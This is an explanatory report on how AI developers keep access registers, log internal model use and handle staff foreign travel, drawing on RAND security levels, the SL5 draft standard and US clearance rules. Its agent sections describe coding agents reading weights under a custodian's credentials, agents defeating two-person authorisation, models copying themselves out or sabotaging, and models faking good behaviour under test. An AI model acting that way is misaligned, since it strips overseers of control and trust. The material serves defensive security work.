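# Tracking staff travel and technical access at AI developers

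## What the two records are and what they are meant to protect

An AI developer that tracks staff travel and technical access keeps two records about the same people, one of what sensitive material they can reach and one of where they go. Suppose a researcher whose account can read the weights of an unreleased model (the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so whoever copies them has the model) books two weeks abroad to see family and speak at a conference. Before she leaves, the company has to decide what it needs to know: what she can open, what she has opened lately, whether she is taking her laptop, and whether any of this is a reason to ask her to change her plans.

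The access register is the company's list of which people and accounts may reach which sensitive material, and on whose approval. To see what an employee actually did, a security team uses the access log, an automatic record of what an account opened, copied or asked a model. An access disclosure is a statement of who can reach or has reached sensitive material, made by staff to the employer or by the employer to an overseer. A travel report is a person's notice to an employer or authority of a trip abroad, given before or after the trip. Travel approval demands much more, because the trip may not begin until somebody consents.

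The records are more useful together. The register is a long list of people, and travel reports give a reason to look at particular ones in a given week. A reader of a travel report needs the register to tell whether the trip matters.

### Files must be copied, know-how leaves with the person

The American research organisation RAND focused its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) on weights because they are the product of everything expensive in making a model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids the cost of training but still needs the model's architecture (its structure before training, which the weights may reveal) and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). RAND also counted at least one case, arguably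 two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked and could not be recovered.

Model weights are protected by their size. Frontier models run to terabytes, and copying time is size divided by speed. Suppose the file is one terabyte and the company caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second. The copy then takes a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, which gives a security team ample time to notice it in the access log. A two-page description of how the company trained the model, at perhaps six kilobytes, passes through the same connection in less than a hundredth of a second. A researcher who remembers what it says can also take that information out without using the connection.

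*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), addresses that second kind of loss. It examines the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year. A rival who acquired a year's worth of methods could in principle get the same performance from about a third of the hardware.

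Such know-how is held in documents, chat channels, laptops and people's memories, and its value has little to do with how hard it is to carry. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism behind today's language models, an idea simple enough for someone to learn by overhearing a phone call. But while stolen weights work immediately, a stolen training method is useful only to someone who has the computers, data and engineers to apply it, or a buyer who does. Some methods give an advantage for years and others for weeks, so a rule that treats everything a researcher knows as permanently dangerous would restrict her for little gain.

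Code falls between weights and methods. Copying it leaves traces, as copying weights does, but developers need it on their own machines. RAND's second security level confines weights to servers, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that a company could ever isolate its methods as completely. Nobody memorises a full training pipeline, which may run to tens of thousands of lines, but the technique that makes it work may be short enough to remember, at only a few lines.

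The fourth thing to protect is the internal model itself, which lacks the public version's restrictions. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on export controls at AI companies, notes that internal models are typically more capable and less constrained than public ones and can produce sensitive technical information on demand. An ordinary file log would miss this, since no sensitive file existed until the model wrote it. The article therefore argues for logging staff's prompts to internal models and the models' responses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that a coding assistant with broad access may show restricted material to someone without permission to see it, in which case the register of permitted people would no longer cover everyone who can obtain that material.

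A good log can come close to settling whether the travelling researcher's account copied the weights, but it can't show what she remembers, and that is the main reason to ask about travel. Abroad she may meet people who want to draw her out, carry a device through places where strangers can get at it, or come under pressure from a government with power over her or her relatives. Experts at the workshop behind the 2026 report ranked human intelligence threats highest, and much of what worried them was staff innocently saying too much in a conference talk or over dinner. This can also happen at home, so foreign travel is only a rough proxy for exposure, and a company that tracks only foreign trips will miss conversations closer to home.

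### Security and accountability

Companies and governments want these records for two purposes that are easy to confuse, security and accountability. Security means stopping weights or know-how from reaching rivals or foreign states. Accountability means letting a board, a regulator or a treaty partner know who holds dangerous capability, whether or not anyone is trying to steal it.

A company could have strong security but weak accountability. For example, three executives might be the only people who can run an unrestricted model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. Even if no rival can get at the model and the access log shows no problems, a board might want to know that those three people have it, who approved their access, and what they have asked it to do.

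The two purposes also call for different handling of the data. A security team wants names, dates and details quickly, and wants nobody else to see them, because a foreign intelligence service could use a register of who knows what to choose people to recruit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat even the key that matches code names to projects as sensitive. Accountability requires sharing some information outside the developer, but it can often be less detailed, such as how many people can copy the weights, in which roles and on whose authority. Accountability also gives much weaker grounds for collecting travel data, since a regulator asking who can switch off a model's safeguards rarely needs to know where a researcher has travelled. The case for travel reports therefore rests almost entirely on security and should be judged on that basis.

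### Who watches, and what they can compel

The employer controls the accounts. It can make travel reports a condition of keeping access, suspend an account during a trip, require staff to leave their laptops behind, and discipline or dismiss people who ignore the rules. It cannot stop anyone at an airport. If a researcher resigns and leaves the country, the company can close her account the same day, but she will still have her know-how.

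Her home government may be able to stop her. China now requires some AI specialists at private firms to obtain official consent before going abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The United States has recently restricted access instead. On 12 June 2026, according to Just Security, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to release two of them to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The missing information mostly concerned customers, but a company that cannot tell which staff have access may also have to shut everyone out.

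Governments can also help AI companies without compelling them to do anything. A presidential memorandum issued a week before that letter directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed help with vetting personnel as one form the partnerships could take. This help matters because employers have no intelligence files of their own to check names against.

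An outside auditor has the least power of the three. It sees only what a contract or statute entitles it to see, and its main sanction is to refuse to sign. Some current proposals give it little role. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most sensitive AI facilities, has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit a facility. That may work for security, but it does not help a regulator who wants someone outside the company to vouch for the result.

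### Where the practice comes from

Nuclear laboratories had to protect their staff's knowledge long before AI developers did, because a weapons programme depends on what its physicists know. In China, the travel restrictions on AI staff grew directly out of older ones. The Straits Times reports that Beijing has for years restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms, and that applying such restrictions to private companies is new.

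Many of the methods used in the United States come from classified government work and the contractors cleared to do it. Executive Order 13587 and its accompanying policy require organisations that handle classified information to run an insider threat programme. An insider here means anyone with legitimate access who misuses it, or is pressured or tricked into misusing it. In such a programme, one team reviews technical records, such as computer logs, alongside non-technical ones, such as personnel files. The American standards agency NIST recommends the same approach to organisations that hold no classified material, and Thiergart and colleagues based their draft on NIST's catalogue of controls. They also borrowed the practice of grading posts by sensitivity and the intelligence agencies' construction rules for secure rooms.

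The third model comes from export-controlled industry. For decades, defence contractors, chipmakers, aerospace firms and universities have kept technology control plans, which are written rules on who may access export-controlled technology and under what safeguards. US arms-export rules already tie access to travel. In certain cases, a firm may screen employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, which include regular trips there.

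AI developers have borrowed these practices from classified work without the legal powers behind them. In classified work, the state decides what is secret, investigates the people who will see it and can prosecute those who leak it. An AI company mostly has to decide for itself what to guard and vet its own staff with commercial tools. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, but list whether it is strong enough as an open question.

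### RAND's five security levels

AI developers and their critics now discuss security using a scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and defined five cumulative levels by the attacker that each should withstand. In the table, the measures for weights come from that report, and those for know-how come from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who kept the same five attackers.

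| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough scale of the attack | Access and travel measures at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Weights: access control and an access log |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights: logs of all sensitive interactions. Know-how: sharing by need to know |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has fewer resources but real access | Weights: an insider threat programme. Know-how: formal lists of named people for each project area |
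| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Know-how: analysis that joins building-entry logs to travel; prior approval for trips, above all to high-risk places |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Know-how: senior approval for high-risk trips, outright bans for some roles; possibly housing on site |

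RAND's security levels cover insiders only from level 3, and RAND says insiders are among the biggest risks for a company that stops at level 2. A developer can therefore keep good logs and meet level 2 but still have no real protection against a researcher who takes its secrets abroad.

RAND based the table on expert judgement rather than counts of thefts prevented, and offers it as a benchmark, not a standard. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but split over the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others held that no system would seriously hinder the strongest states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 20 participants, found the same pattern for measures that do a lot of harm to productivity and culture, though people who stressed either the need for these measures or their drawbacks rarely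 denied the other. Travel approval falls in that disputed range, and is a considered recommendation for a particular threat rather than a proven safeguard.

Most later work has focused on level 5, the top of the scale. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable, and a task force was founded in March 2025 to change that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which sets out the task force's aims, acknowledges that current best practice at AI companies falls short of the level. The task force's draft standard of March 2026 aims to make level 5 available by 2028 or 2029. It also extends what a company must guard beyond the most capable models to include the research and software behind them and the models' inputs and outputs. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote both RAND reports, goes further and proposes a national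 effort to reach the level.

The 2026 extension to know-how matters most for travel. It adds six to RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights, among them former employees and elicitation (drawing secrets out of someone in conversation). It also lets a company choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for know-how if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. The know-how benchmark doesn't require travel approval at level 2, but at level 4 the researcher would need permission before booking a trip.

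## Deciding whose access counts and keeping the access register

Somebody will read the travelling researcher's travel report with care if the access register lists her among the people who can copy weights, but probably nobody will if it lists her as a product manager, even if an old permission still lets her account open the weight files.

The company keeps the register by repeating five steps. It lists the material worth guarding, grades each job by the harm its access could do, records each grant of access, compares those records with the access its systems allow, and withdraws any access that nobody has approved. A hypothetical developer with 5,000 staff might have 3,000 with no sensitive access, 1,700 who can query unreleased models, 270 who see training code or run tests for dangerous capabilities, and 30 who can copy the weights.

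### Listing the assets

Staff can have several kinds of access to a model. Someone with query access can send prompts and read the replies. Someone with fine-tuning access can train the model further, which may be enough to remove its safety behaviour. Someone who can read the weights can take a copy of the whole model. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide to what companies should tell regulators, recommend counting staff separately for each kind of access. They include access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, which a company could easily forget because nobody works on them any more.

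They also want a separate count of people who can use "helpful-only" models, which lack the safety filters public models have. Testers need these versions to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. If 50 of the 1,700 people with query access can use a helpful-only version, those 50 could do much more harm than the rest, but a register that records only "can query unreleased models" wouldn't distinguish them.

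The list also goes out of date. OpenAI staff used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its release, according to Delaney and colleagues, and Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During such a period, no outsider has query access. Once a company releases the model to everyone, ordinary query access needs little protection, but the weights need as much as before. A company that doesn't revise its list at each release will end up monitoring people for access that any customer can buy.

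### Grading the posts

Companies grade posts rather than people, so a person's grade changes when they change jobs. For foreign staff, Just Security proposes a scale that borrows from US government vetting. Most people would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models, or who run tests involving weapons or hacking, would get a closer look at their foreign contacts. The few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards would face the most rigorous scrutiny. If the invented developer applied this scale to everyone, up to 1,970 people, almost two in five of its staff, would need the closer look. Most of them would need it only because they can query an unreleased model, so there is good reason to separate ordinary versions from helpful-only ones before deciding how closely to vet them.

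The most detailed public scheme is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. It gives every post one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, and requires the company to review each post's level every year and whenever the post's duties change.

| Level | Access | Screening | Monitoring | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline corporate access | Disclosure form, with a new check every 18 months | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality and acknowledgement of monitoring |
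| SenL-2 | Left to a separate document | Disclosure form | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Left to a separate document | Disclosure form | Heavier than SenL-2, details left to a separate document | Adds reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Left to a separate document | Adds verified interviews with the person and with referees | Heavier than SenL-3, details left to a separate document | Adds notice of travel and acknowledgement of two-person authorisation |
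| SenL-5 | Custody of the weights, in separate compartments | As for SenL-4, with a new check every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on compartmented systems | Adds special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

The draft's disclosure form, the "Private SF-86", is modeled on the questionnaire that applicants for a US security clearance fill in, but a company can check the answers only against sources that the law opens to private employers.

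Repeat checks happen at similar intervals for all staff, so the number at each tier depends mostly on headcount. Suppose the 3,000 staff with no sensitive access are all at SenL-1. At one check every 18 months, they need 2,000 checks a year, while the 30 weight custodians, at one every 13 months, need about 28. Even if everyone in between were on the fastest schedule, more than half of all repeat checks would go to people with no sensitive access. Higher tiers get deeper checks but not many more of them, so a company short of investigators could lengthen the interval for the lowest tier with little loss.

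A company could not run the scheme from the draft alone, because Thiergart and colleagues put the full tier definitions, the treatment of borderline posts and the criteria for passing or failing someone in a separate document, the Sensitivity Levels Framework of November 2025. It also covers the monitoring techniques, the thresholds for action and the safeguards for people who start work before their vetting ends. The tier definitions, for example, can greatly change how many staff must report their travel. Notice of travel begins at SenL-4, so 300 staff must report their trips if the 270 people who see training code or run dangerous tests belong at that level, but only the 30 custodians must if those 270 belong at SenL-3.

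The draft's appendix of open questions adds two about personnel. The first is what should count as equivalent screening for non-US citizens and for offices abroad. A form that asks about homes, jobs and associates is useful only if someone can check the answers, which is much harder for a researcher who spent her first 25 years in another country. The second is whether companies can carry out the monitoring at all in states with strict privacy laws. The appendix names Illinois and California, where most leading US developers have their headquarters.

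The vetting scheme may still change. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later wording of the screening rule, offers two options for the most sensitive posts. The government could investigate staff using its existing powers, or companies could apply the five levels themselves, ideally with some government information. The task force considers the first option stronger and describes vetting at the top tiers as an active area of research. This wording comes from a copy on a private website, so it may not be final.

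### Recording each grant

A useful register entry lists the account, the person responsible for it, the asset, and what the account may do with it (query, fine-tune, read or copy). It also records the reason for access, the approver and the end date. Recording the approver gives a later reviewer someone to ask. People will forget to revoke access, and an end date makes a forgotten grant lapse instead of lasting for years. Anyone who still needs the access will ask for it back.

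Some developers may already work this way with their riskiest models. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed AI companies and asked whether they restrict access to helpful-only models to staff who apply with a legitimate research need, and grant it only for a limited time.

Expiry dates take up approvers' time. If all 2,000 people with sensitive access at the invented developer had to renew every 90 days, managers would face about 8,000 decisions a year and would soon approve them without reading. Requiring 90-day renewal only for the 300 most sensitive posts, and yearly renewal for the other 1,700, cuts the total to about 2,900. The company gives up little protection, since the 1,700 can't copy anything that would be hard to replace.

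For work on the weights, the draft standard requires two people to authorise each sensitive operation, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. Thiergart and colleagues want the company to enforce this technically, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. They support the rule because private vetting may well miss a capable spy, who would then still need an accomplice or a colleague who approves requests carelessly. NIST's catalogue of controls suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder, and advises companies to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second person could be dangerous.

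The same principle applies to the hardened rooms from which staff can reach the protected network. Anyone without SenL-5, including SenL-4 staff, needs a SenL-5 escort to enter, and two authorised people must be present at all times. If the invented developer's staff worked in one such room around the clock, keeping two custodians there would take 336 hours a week, the full working time of more than eight of its 30 custodians. Escorting visitors elsewhere would take more time. A company that trains models at several sites would have to appoint more custodians, which would increase the number of people who can reach the weights.

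### Comparing the register with the systems

The register shows the access the company approved, which may differ from what the company's systems allow. For example, someone may change teams but stay in an old permission group, or an engineer may open up a folder to fix a fault and forget to restrict it again.

Suppose the invented developer queries its storage system for the accounts that can read the weights. The register lists 30 accounts and the system returns 37, including all 30 on the register, so seven are unexplained. The security team has to compare names because the totals can match even when the lists differ. If the system had returned 30 accounts, two of them could still have been unapproved, with two custodians missing because their access had broken.

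The team then checks the access log for the past 90 days, which shows reads by 26 of the 30 approved accounts and two of the seven others. If the team had compared the register only with the log, it would have found those two but missed the five that had never used their access, even though a thief could make use of any of the seven.

Suppose the seven turn out as follows:

| Unapproved accounts | Read the weights in 90 days? | What the team does |
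|---|---|---|
| Three engineers who moved to product teams | No | Removes the access and tells them |
| A contractor whose approval has expired | No | Removes the access; any new grant needs a new approval |
| A former employee whose account nobody closed | No | Closes the account and checks for any use since the leaving date |
| A backup service that copies the weights every night | Yes | Names an owner, limits the service to its task and enters it in the register |
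| A coding agent using a custodian's credentials | Yes | Suspends it, replaces the credentials and examines everything it read and sent |

The team should suspend the five unused accounts before asking any questions, since nobody's work depends on them. Stopping the backup service without warning could do serious damage, so two people need to make that decision. The team also reviews the four approved custodians who haven't opened the weights in 90 days and removes any who don't need access. If all four are removed, the next check should find 27 accounts: 26 custodians and the backup service.

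Five of the seven errors happened because somebody changed roles, finished a contract or left, and nobody told the people who run the storage system. Cleaning up the list fixes this quarter's errors, but having the personnel system close access automatically on the day someone changes roles or leaves would prevent most of the errors next quarter.

How often to run the comparison depends on how fast a thief could copy data. If accounts become unapproved at random times, each stays open on average for half the interval between checks, which is six months for a yearly check and three and a half days for a weekly one. The one-terabyte file in the earlier example took about eleven and a half days to copy through a capped connection. A weekly check would find an unapproved account before such a copy finished, but a monthly check might not.

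Whoever finds the seven accounts can't tell from the log alone whether they are looking at a clerical error or a theft. That is partly why the draft standard calls for an insider threat programme that brings together information security, personnel security, lawyers, human resources and building security. In this case, human resources would know that the three engineers moved in March, and building security could say whether the contractor still comes to the office. NIST adds that some kinds of insider crime tend to follow visible trouble at work, such as long-running grievances or conflicts with colleagues. It also warns that using personnel files this way raises serious privacy concerns, so it wants lawyers involved. When warning signs appear, the draft calls for the team to take protective action, which can include suspending access, but leaves the thresholds to the separate framework.

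### Software agents need entries too

Of the seven accounts, the coding agent's is the hardest to deal with. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and many agents work under the login of the person who started them. If a custodian asks an agent to repair a script, it may be able to read everything she can read. If it then opens the weights at three in the morning while she is asleep, the log will record the access under her account.

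An agent also makes it harder to say how many people have access. If this one takes requests from a chat channel with 40 members, any of them might get it to fetch something from the weights store, though the register names only the custodian. An agent can also undermine two-person authorisation. If one custodian makes a request and an agent holding another custodian's credentials approves it, only one person has made a decision.

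So far the danger comes from people using agents, but agents might also do damage by themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on companies' internal use of their models, counts access by AI systems, as well as by individuals, as privileged access to an internal model. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) goes further and argues that an AI model can meet the usual definition of an insider risk. The definition requires authorised access and actions that could damage national security, but it doesn't require malice, since a careless employee can be an insider risk too. This avoids a long argument about whether a model can intend anything. An agent that copies weights to an insecure server does the same damage whether it meant to or misunderstood its task.

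Official and industry documents have also begun to treat AI models as possible insider threats. Delaney and colleagues report that, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories are asked to guard against insider threats, including models that copy themselves out of a company's systems or carry out sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues also class misaligned models as insider threats, but their draft has no measures specific to such models. They expect the defences against foreign states to cover much of the problem and may add more measures in later versions.

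For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should work on. A framework for granting and auditing AI agents' permissions came third in importance. The paper discloses that one author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The ranking reflects these experts' opinions, and no one has yet shown that such a framework would work.

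An agent's register entry and log both need more detail than a person's. The entry should name a person responsible for the agent and give the agent its own identity, so that the log can separate its actions from those of the human who started it. Delaney and colleagues suggest recording whether a model can run commands or change code, with what privileges, and whether it can raise its own level of access. If it can raise its own access, the rest of the entry is of little use. Prompt Risk DB, which reproduces an entry from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, recommends logging an agent's intermediate steps, its use of data and tools, and its identity.

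A model has no referees to interview, so the nearest substitute for vetting an agent is to test its behaviour, for instance by giving it what looks like an unwatched opportunity to break the rules and seeing whether it does. Delaney and colleagues list such tests as evidence about a model's motives, but warn that models sometimes fake good behaviour. They add that internal systems change through many small updates, which can add up to something much riskier than the version the company assessed. An agent's approval should therefore lapse when the model behind it changes or when it gains a powerful new tool.

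### Logging what people ask the models

Suppose one of the 270 testers asks an internal model a series of chemistry questions and gets a usable method for making a nerve agent. The file log records only that she used the model, which is part of her job. A separate Just Security article on model outputs and export law argues that today's leading models can probably produce technical information that US export rules control, including information about weapons and about technology with both civil and military uses.

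Just Security's article on vetting gives three reasons for logging prompts and replies as well. People who know that a log exists are less likely to misuse the model. The log also helps the company find violations and gives it the records it needs to report them voluntarily to the government.

*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* argues for logging mainly because of risks from the models themselves. It says companies should, at a minimum, log all internal use of their leading models, search the logs for signs that a model is scheming against them, and follow up what they find. The same records could also be used to track staff access, which makes the expense easier to justify. The legal and personal stakes differ, though. A company searching for misbehaving models may not need to know which employee typed the prompt, and it could hide the names until there is a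 reason to reveal them.

Just Security does not estimate the cost. Storage would be cheap. If 2,000 people each have 100 exchanges a day with internal models, at ten kilobytes per exchange, the log grows by two gigabytes a day. Reading it all at one minute per exchange would take more than 400 full-time reviewers. Agents add to the log too, and can produce far more text than people do, so software has to do nearly all the reading. Delaney and colleagues want companies that use an AI model as the reviewer to report what share of known bad behaviour the model catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

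The log is also dangerous to keep. Researchers paste code, results and half-formed ideas into their prompts, so a complete log puts in one place the know-how that the company has tried to keep separate. In the chemistry example, it would also contain the method for the nerve agent. A rival could also use the logged replies to reproduce the model. The log therefore belongs on the asset list, and the people who can search it need their own grades and entries.

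Some of what staff type will be personal. GitLab's *LLM logging*, the software company's instructions to its own developers, forbids logging users' inputs and complete prompts that contain user data unless someone has explicitly permitted it. The rule is meant to protect GitLab's users, not to guard a dangerous model, but it shows that full logging is optional and reduces privacy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes a possible compromise, offered to business customers, in which software reviews the content inside encrypted storage that the customer controls. OpenAI sees only an alert's category and severity unless the customer shares more. An AI developer could treat its own staff similarly, with a human reading the text only after an alert and with a second person's agreement. I would be cautious about applying this to staff, because employees don't control their employer's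 storage the way customers control their own.

A company also has to decide how long to keep the log. The Future of Life Institute's survey asked companies whether they log all inputs and outputs from internal use and keep them for at least 30 days. Thirty days is too short if the travelling researcher comes home after two weeks and a concern about the trip emerges a month later, because the prompts she wrote before leaving would already have been deleted. But keeping everything for years would make the log a more valuable target. A company could delete most of the text after a month or two and keep an index of which account used which model and when for longer, though the index wouldn't include the model's answers.

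### What the developers have published

The leading companies have published much less about their registers than about their models. Anthropic has been the most direct about the limits of its protection. Its February 2026 risk report, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, places sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3, one of the safety levels in the company's framework. Defending against them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Anthropic thus did not then claim to be able to stop the people whom travel reports are meant to help catch, such as an employee working with a foreign intelligence service. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview confirms that helpful-only versions existed alongside the standard model, and describes a 24-hour review before the company began using the model internally.

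OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to withstand malicious people inside or outside the company, as well as misaligned models. In its answers to a July survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company cited extra safety and security controls during development, whether or not it later releases the model. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework describes measures for high-stakes internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. That passage covers how models behave and contains little about which staff can access them.

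Meta and xAI also have frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes both in its comparison of twelve. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists the security of model weights as a common component, defined as keeping unauthorised actors from reaching them. That definition covers hackers better than custodians, who are authorised to access the weights but could still steal them.

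None of these statements gives the number of people who can copy a model's weights, or how often anyone checks the list. Delaney and colleagues ask for approximate headcounts at each level of access, and acknowledge that their recommendations on insiders go beyond current industry practice. They propose that companies send the figures to regulators in a confidential annex, because a detailed description of the controls could help an insider get round them. To report honestly, the invented developer would have to disclose both the 30 accounts it had approved for access to the weights and the 37 that could read them.

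## Collecting travel reports and deciding when a trip needs permission

Once a developer knows who can access its weights and methods, it has to decide what to require of those people when they travel abroad. The least restrictive option is to have them report their trips. The developer can also brief them before a trip and debrief them afterwards, require them to get approval before they go, or forbid some trips altogether.

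Suppose the travelling researcher is again one of the 30 people at the invented developer who can copy the weights. She flies from San Francisco to Singapore by way of Tokyo, speaks at a four-day machine learning conference, and then spends ten days with her parents, who live there. At the conference, a stranger who has read her papers takes her to dinner and asks how her team cut its training costs. Later she makes an unplanned day trip to Malaysia by bus. Without a travel rule, the company learns about the dinner and the day trip only if she mentions them.

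### Reporting a trip

The most developed American rules on travel reports apply to people with security clearances. They come from Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), which the Director of National Intelligence signed in December 2016 and which took effect in June 2017. The directive covers anyone with access to classified information, as well as people in "sensitive positions", who could damage national security through their jobs even without such access.

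ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing for government staff, gives the reasons for collecting travel reports. Foreign intelligence officers may approach a traveller directly, befriend her at a professional conference, watch her, or have her questioned at an airport. If her employer knows where she is going and whom she will meet, it can warn her beforehand and help if something goes wrong. Foreign intelligence services also work in countries friendly to the United States, so a trip to Singapore can matter as much as a trip to a rival state.

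Private contractors came under the directive later. Those that handle classified information follow 32 CFR Part 117, a rulebook that took effect in February 2021. Its reporting section, eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, requires both the contractors and their cleared employees to follow SEAD 3. The Defense Department delayed the travel part until 24 August 2022 because of the volume of reports. More than a million cleared employees work at 12,000 contractor facilities, according to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) first had to build a tool for submitting reports in bulk. Employees must still tell their company's security officer before each trip, but a company using the tool can upload the reports as rarely as every 30 days, so the government may learn of a two-week trip after it has ended.

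According to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Job Aid* (2022), a checklist for security officers, a traveller reports her itinerary, passport details, an emergency contact and the names of any foreign companions. She also lists the foreign governments, companies or citizens she plans to meet and the reason for each meeting. Most of the deadlines below come from DCSA's guidance to contractors, *Industrial Security Letter ISL 2021-02* (2021).

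| Situation | What a contractor's cleared employee must do |
|---|---|
| Planned private trip | Submit the full itinerary before leaving |
| Change to the itinerary | Report it within five business days of returning |
| Unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico | Report it within five business days of returning |
| Emergency trip | Tell the security officer before leaving if possible; submit the itinerary within five business days of returning |
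| Employee who lives abroad | Report every private trip outside the country of residence; one report may cover up to 120 days |
| Trip in direct support of a US government contract | Nothing |
| Trip to Puerto Rico, Guam or another US territory | Nothing, since this is not foreign travel |

ClearanceJobs' *Border Hops and Layover Jaunts* (2026) warns clearance holders that the rules also cover a layover if they leave the airport's transit zone. If the researcher held a clearance and went into Tokyo for lunch, she would have to include Japan in her report. She would have five business days after coming home to add Malaysia. She would also have to report the conference, even though it was for work, because DCSA counts a trip as official only when it directly supports a US government contract. A talk given for a private employer is "unofficial" travel, like a holiday.

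Reporting is the least burdensome of the four choices. It takes the traveller perhaps 15 minutes, leaves her free to go, and helps the security team decide which weeks of the access log to read closely. It can also cover departing employees. DCSA requires contractors to report immediately any foreign travel by a cleared employee who is leaving, and an AI developer has the same reason to ask, since a departing researcher takes her know-how to her next job.

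The weakness of travel reports is that the traveller writes them. An employee who has arranged to sell a training method will describe the trip as a holiday. Reports do more to protect honest staff from other people than to expose dishonest staff, but they protect staff only if the company acts on them before the trip starts.

### Adding a briefing and a debriefing

On paper, SEAD 3 requires staff to get approval for a private trip as well as report it. For contractors, the Defense Department has made that approval almost automatic, and no one has to decide whether the trip is a good idea. The department treats a trip as approved once the employee has given notice and an itinerary, and the company has reported the trip and sent her a link to the government's travel-safety tips. If she is going to a country named in the intelligence agencies' threat assessment, the company must also arrange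 a briefing with a DCSA counterintelligence agent.

The country list is an imprecise way to choose who gets briefed in person, because the assessment is a general survey of threats. Mexico appears in it, for example, but under the job aid travellers to Mexico need no briefing. An AI developer could instead choose by what travellers have access to and why they are travelling. A custodian of the weights who was speaking at a conference would get half an hour with the security team, wherever the conference was. They could go through which of her methods the company has published and agree on a polite answer to a question about training costs, and the team would give her a number to call.

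After the trip, DCSA asks for a debriefing only if the traveller had contact with a foreign intelligence service or noticed something unusual or suspicious. She also has to report unplanned contacts with foreign citizens, companies or governments, and any trouble with the law or customs. These rules depend on her recognising what happened, but skilled elicitation feels like a pleasant dinner with someone who admires her work, so she might not think it worth reporting.

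A routine debriefing asks everyone the same few questions: who took a particular interest in your work, what did they want to know, and have they been in touch since? One traveler's answers may mean little by themselves. But if two colleagues also met the same man, at conferences in Vienna and Montreal, and he asked all three about training costs, the security team can see a pattern that none of them could have seen alone.

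Briefings take much more staff time than reports. Suppose each of the invented developer's 2,000 people with sensitive access makes two foreign trips a year. If a security officer needs ten minutes for each report and an hour to brief and debrief the traveller, doing both for every trip takes about 4,700 hours a year, or between two and three full-time staff. If only the 300 people in the most sensitive posts report, and only the 30 custodians get briefings, the total falls to 160 hours, about a month's work for one person. The company could then brief other travellers if there is a reason in their reports, such as an invitation from an unfamiliar host who is paying for everything.

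### Stricter laboratories, lighter universities

The American nuclear weapons laboratories require more than the Defense Department does. Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE and SNL Reporting Requirements* (2026), a staff guide revised in June, requires clearance holders and applicants to report personal trips to any country at least 30 calendar days ahead. In an emergency, they must tell management and then file the report as soon as they return. A month's notice gives the laboratory time to arrange a briefing, whereas a contractor's employee can meet the DCSA deadline by reporting the day before leaving.

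Sandia's rules for staff without clearances are more useful to an AI developer, because most of a developer's staff have no clearance either. These employees have to report any travel to a country on the laboratory's sensitive list. They also have to report a trip to any other country if they will discuss sensitive subjects there, or expect to discuss them with citizens of a sensitive country, even in a chance meeting. They don't have to report an ordinary holiday in a country that isn't on the list.

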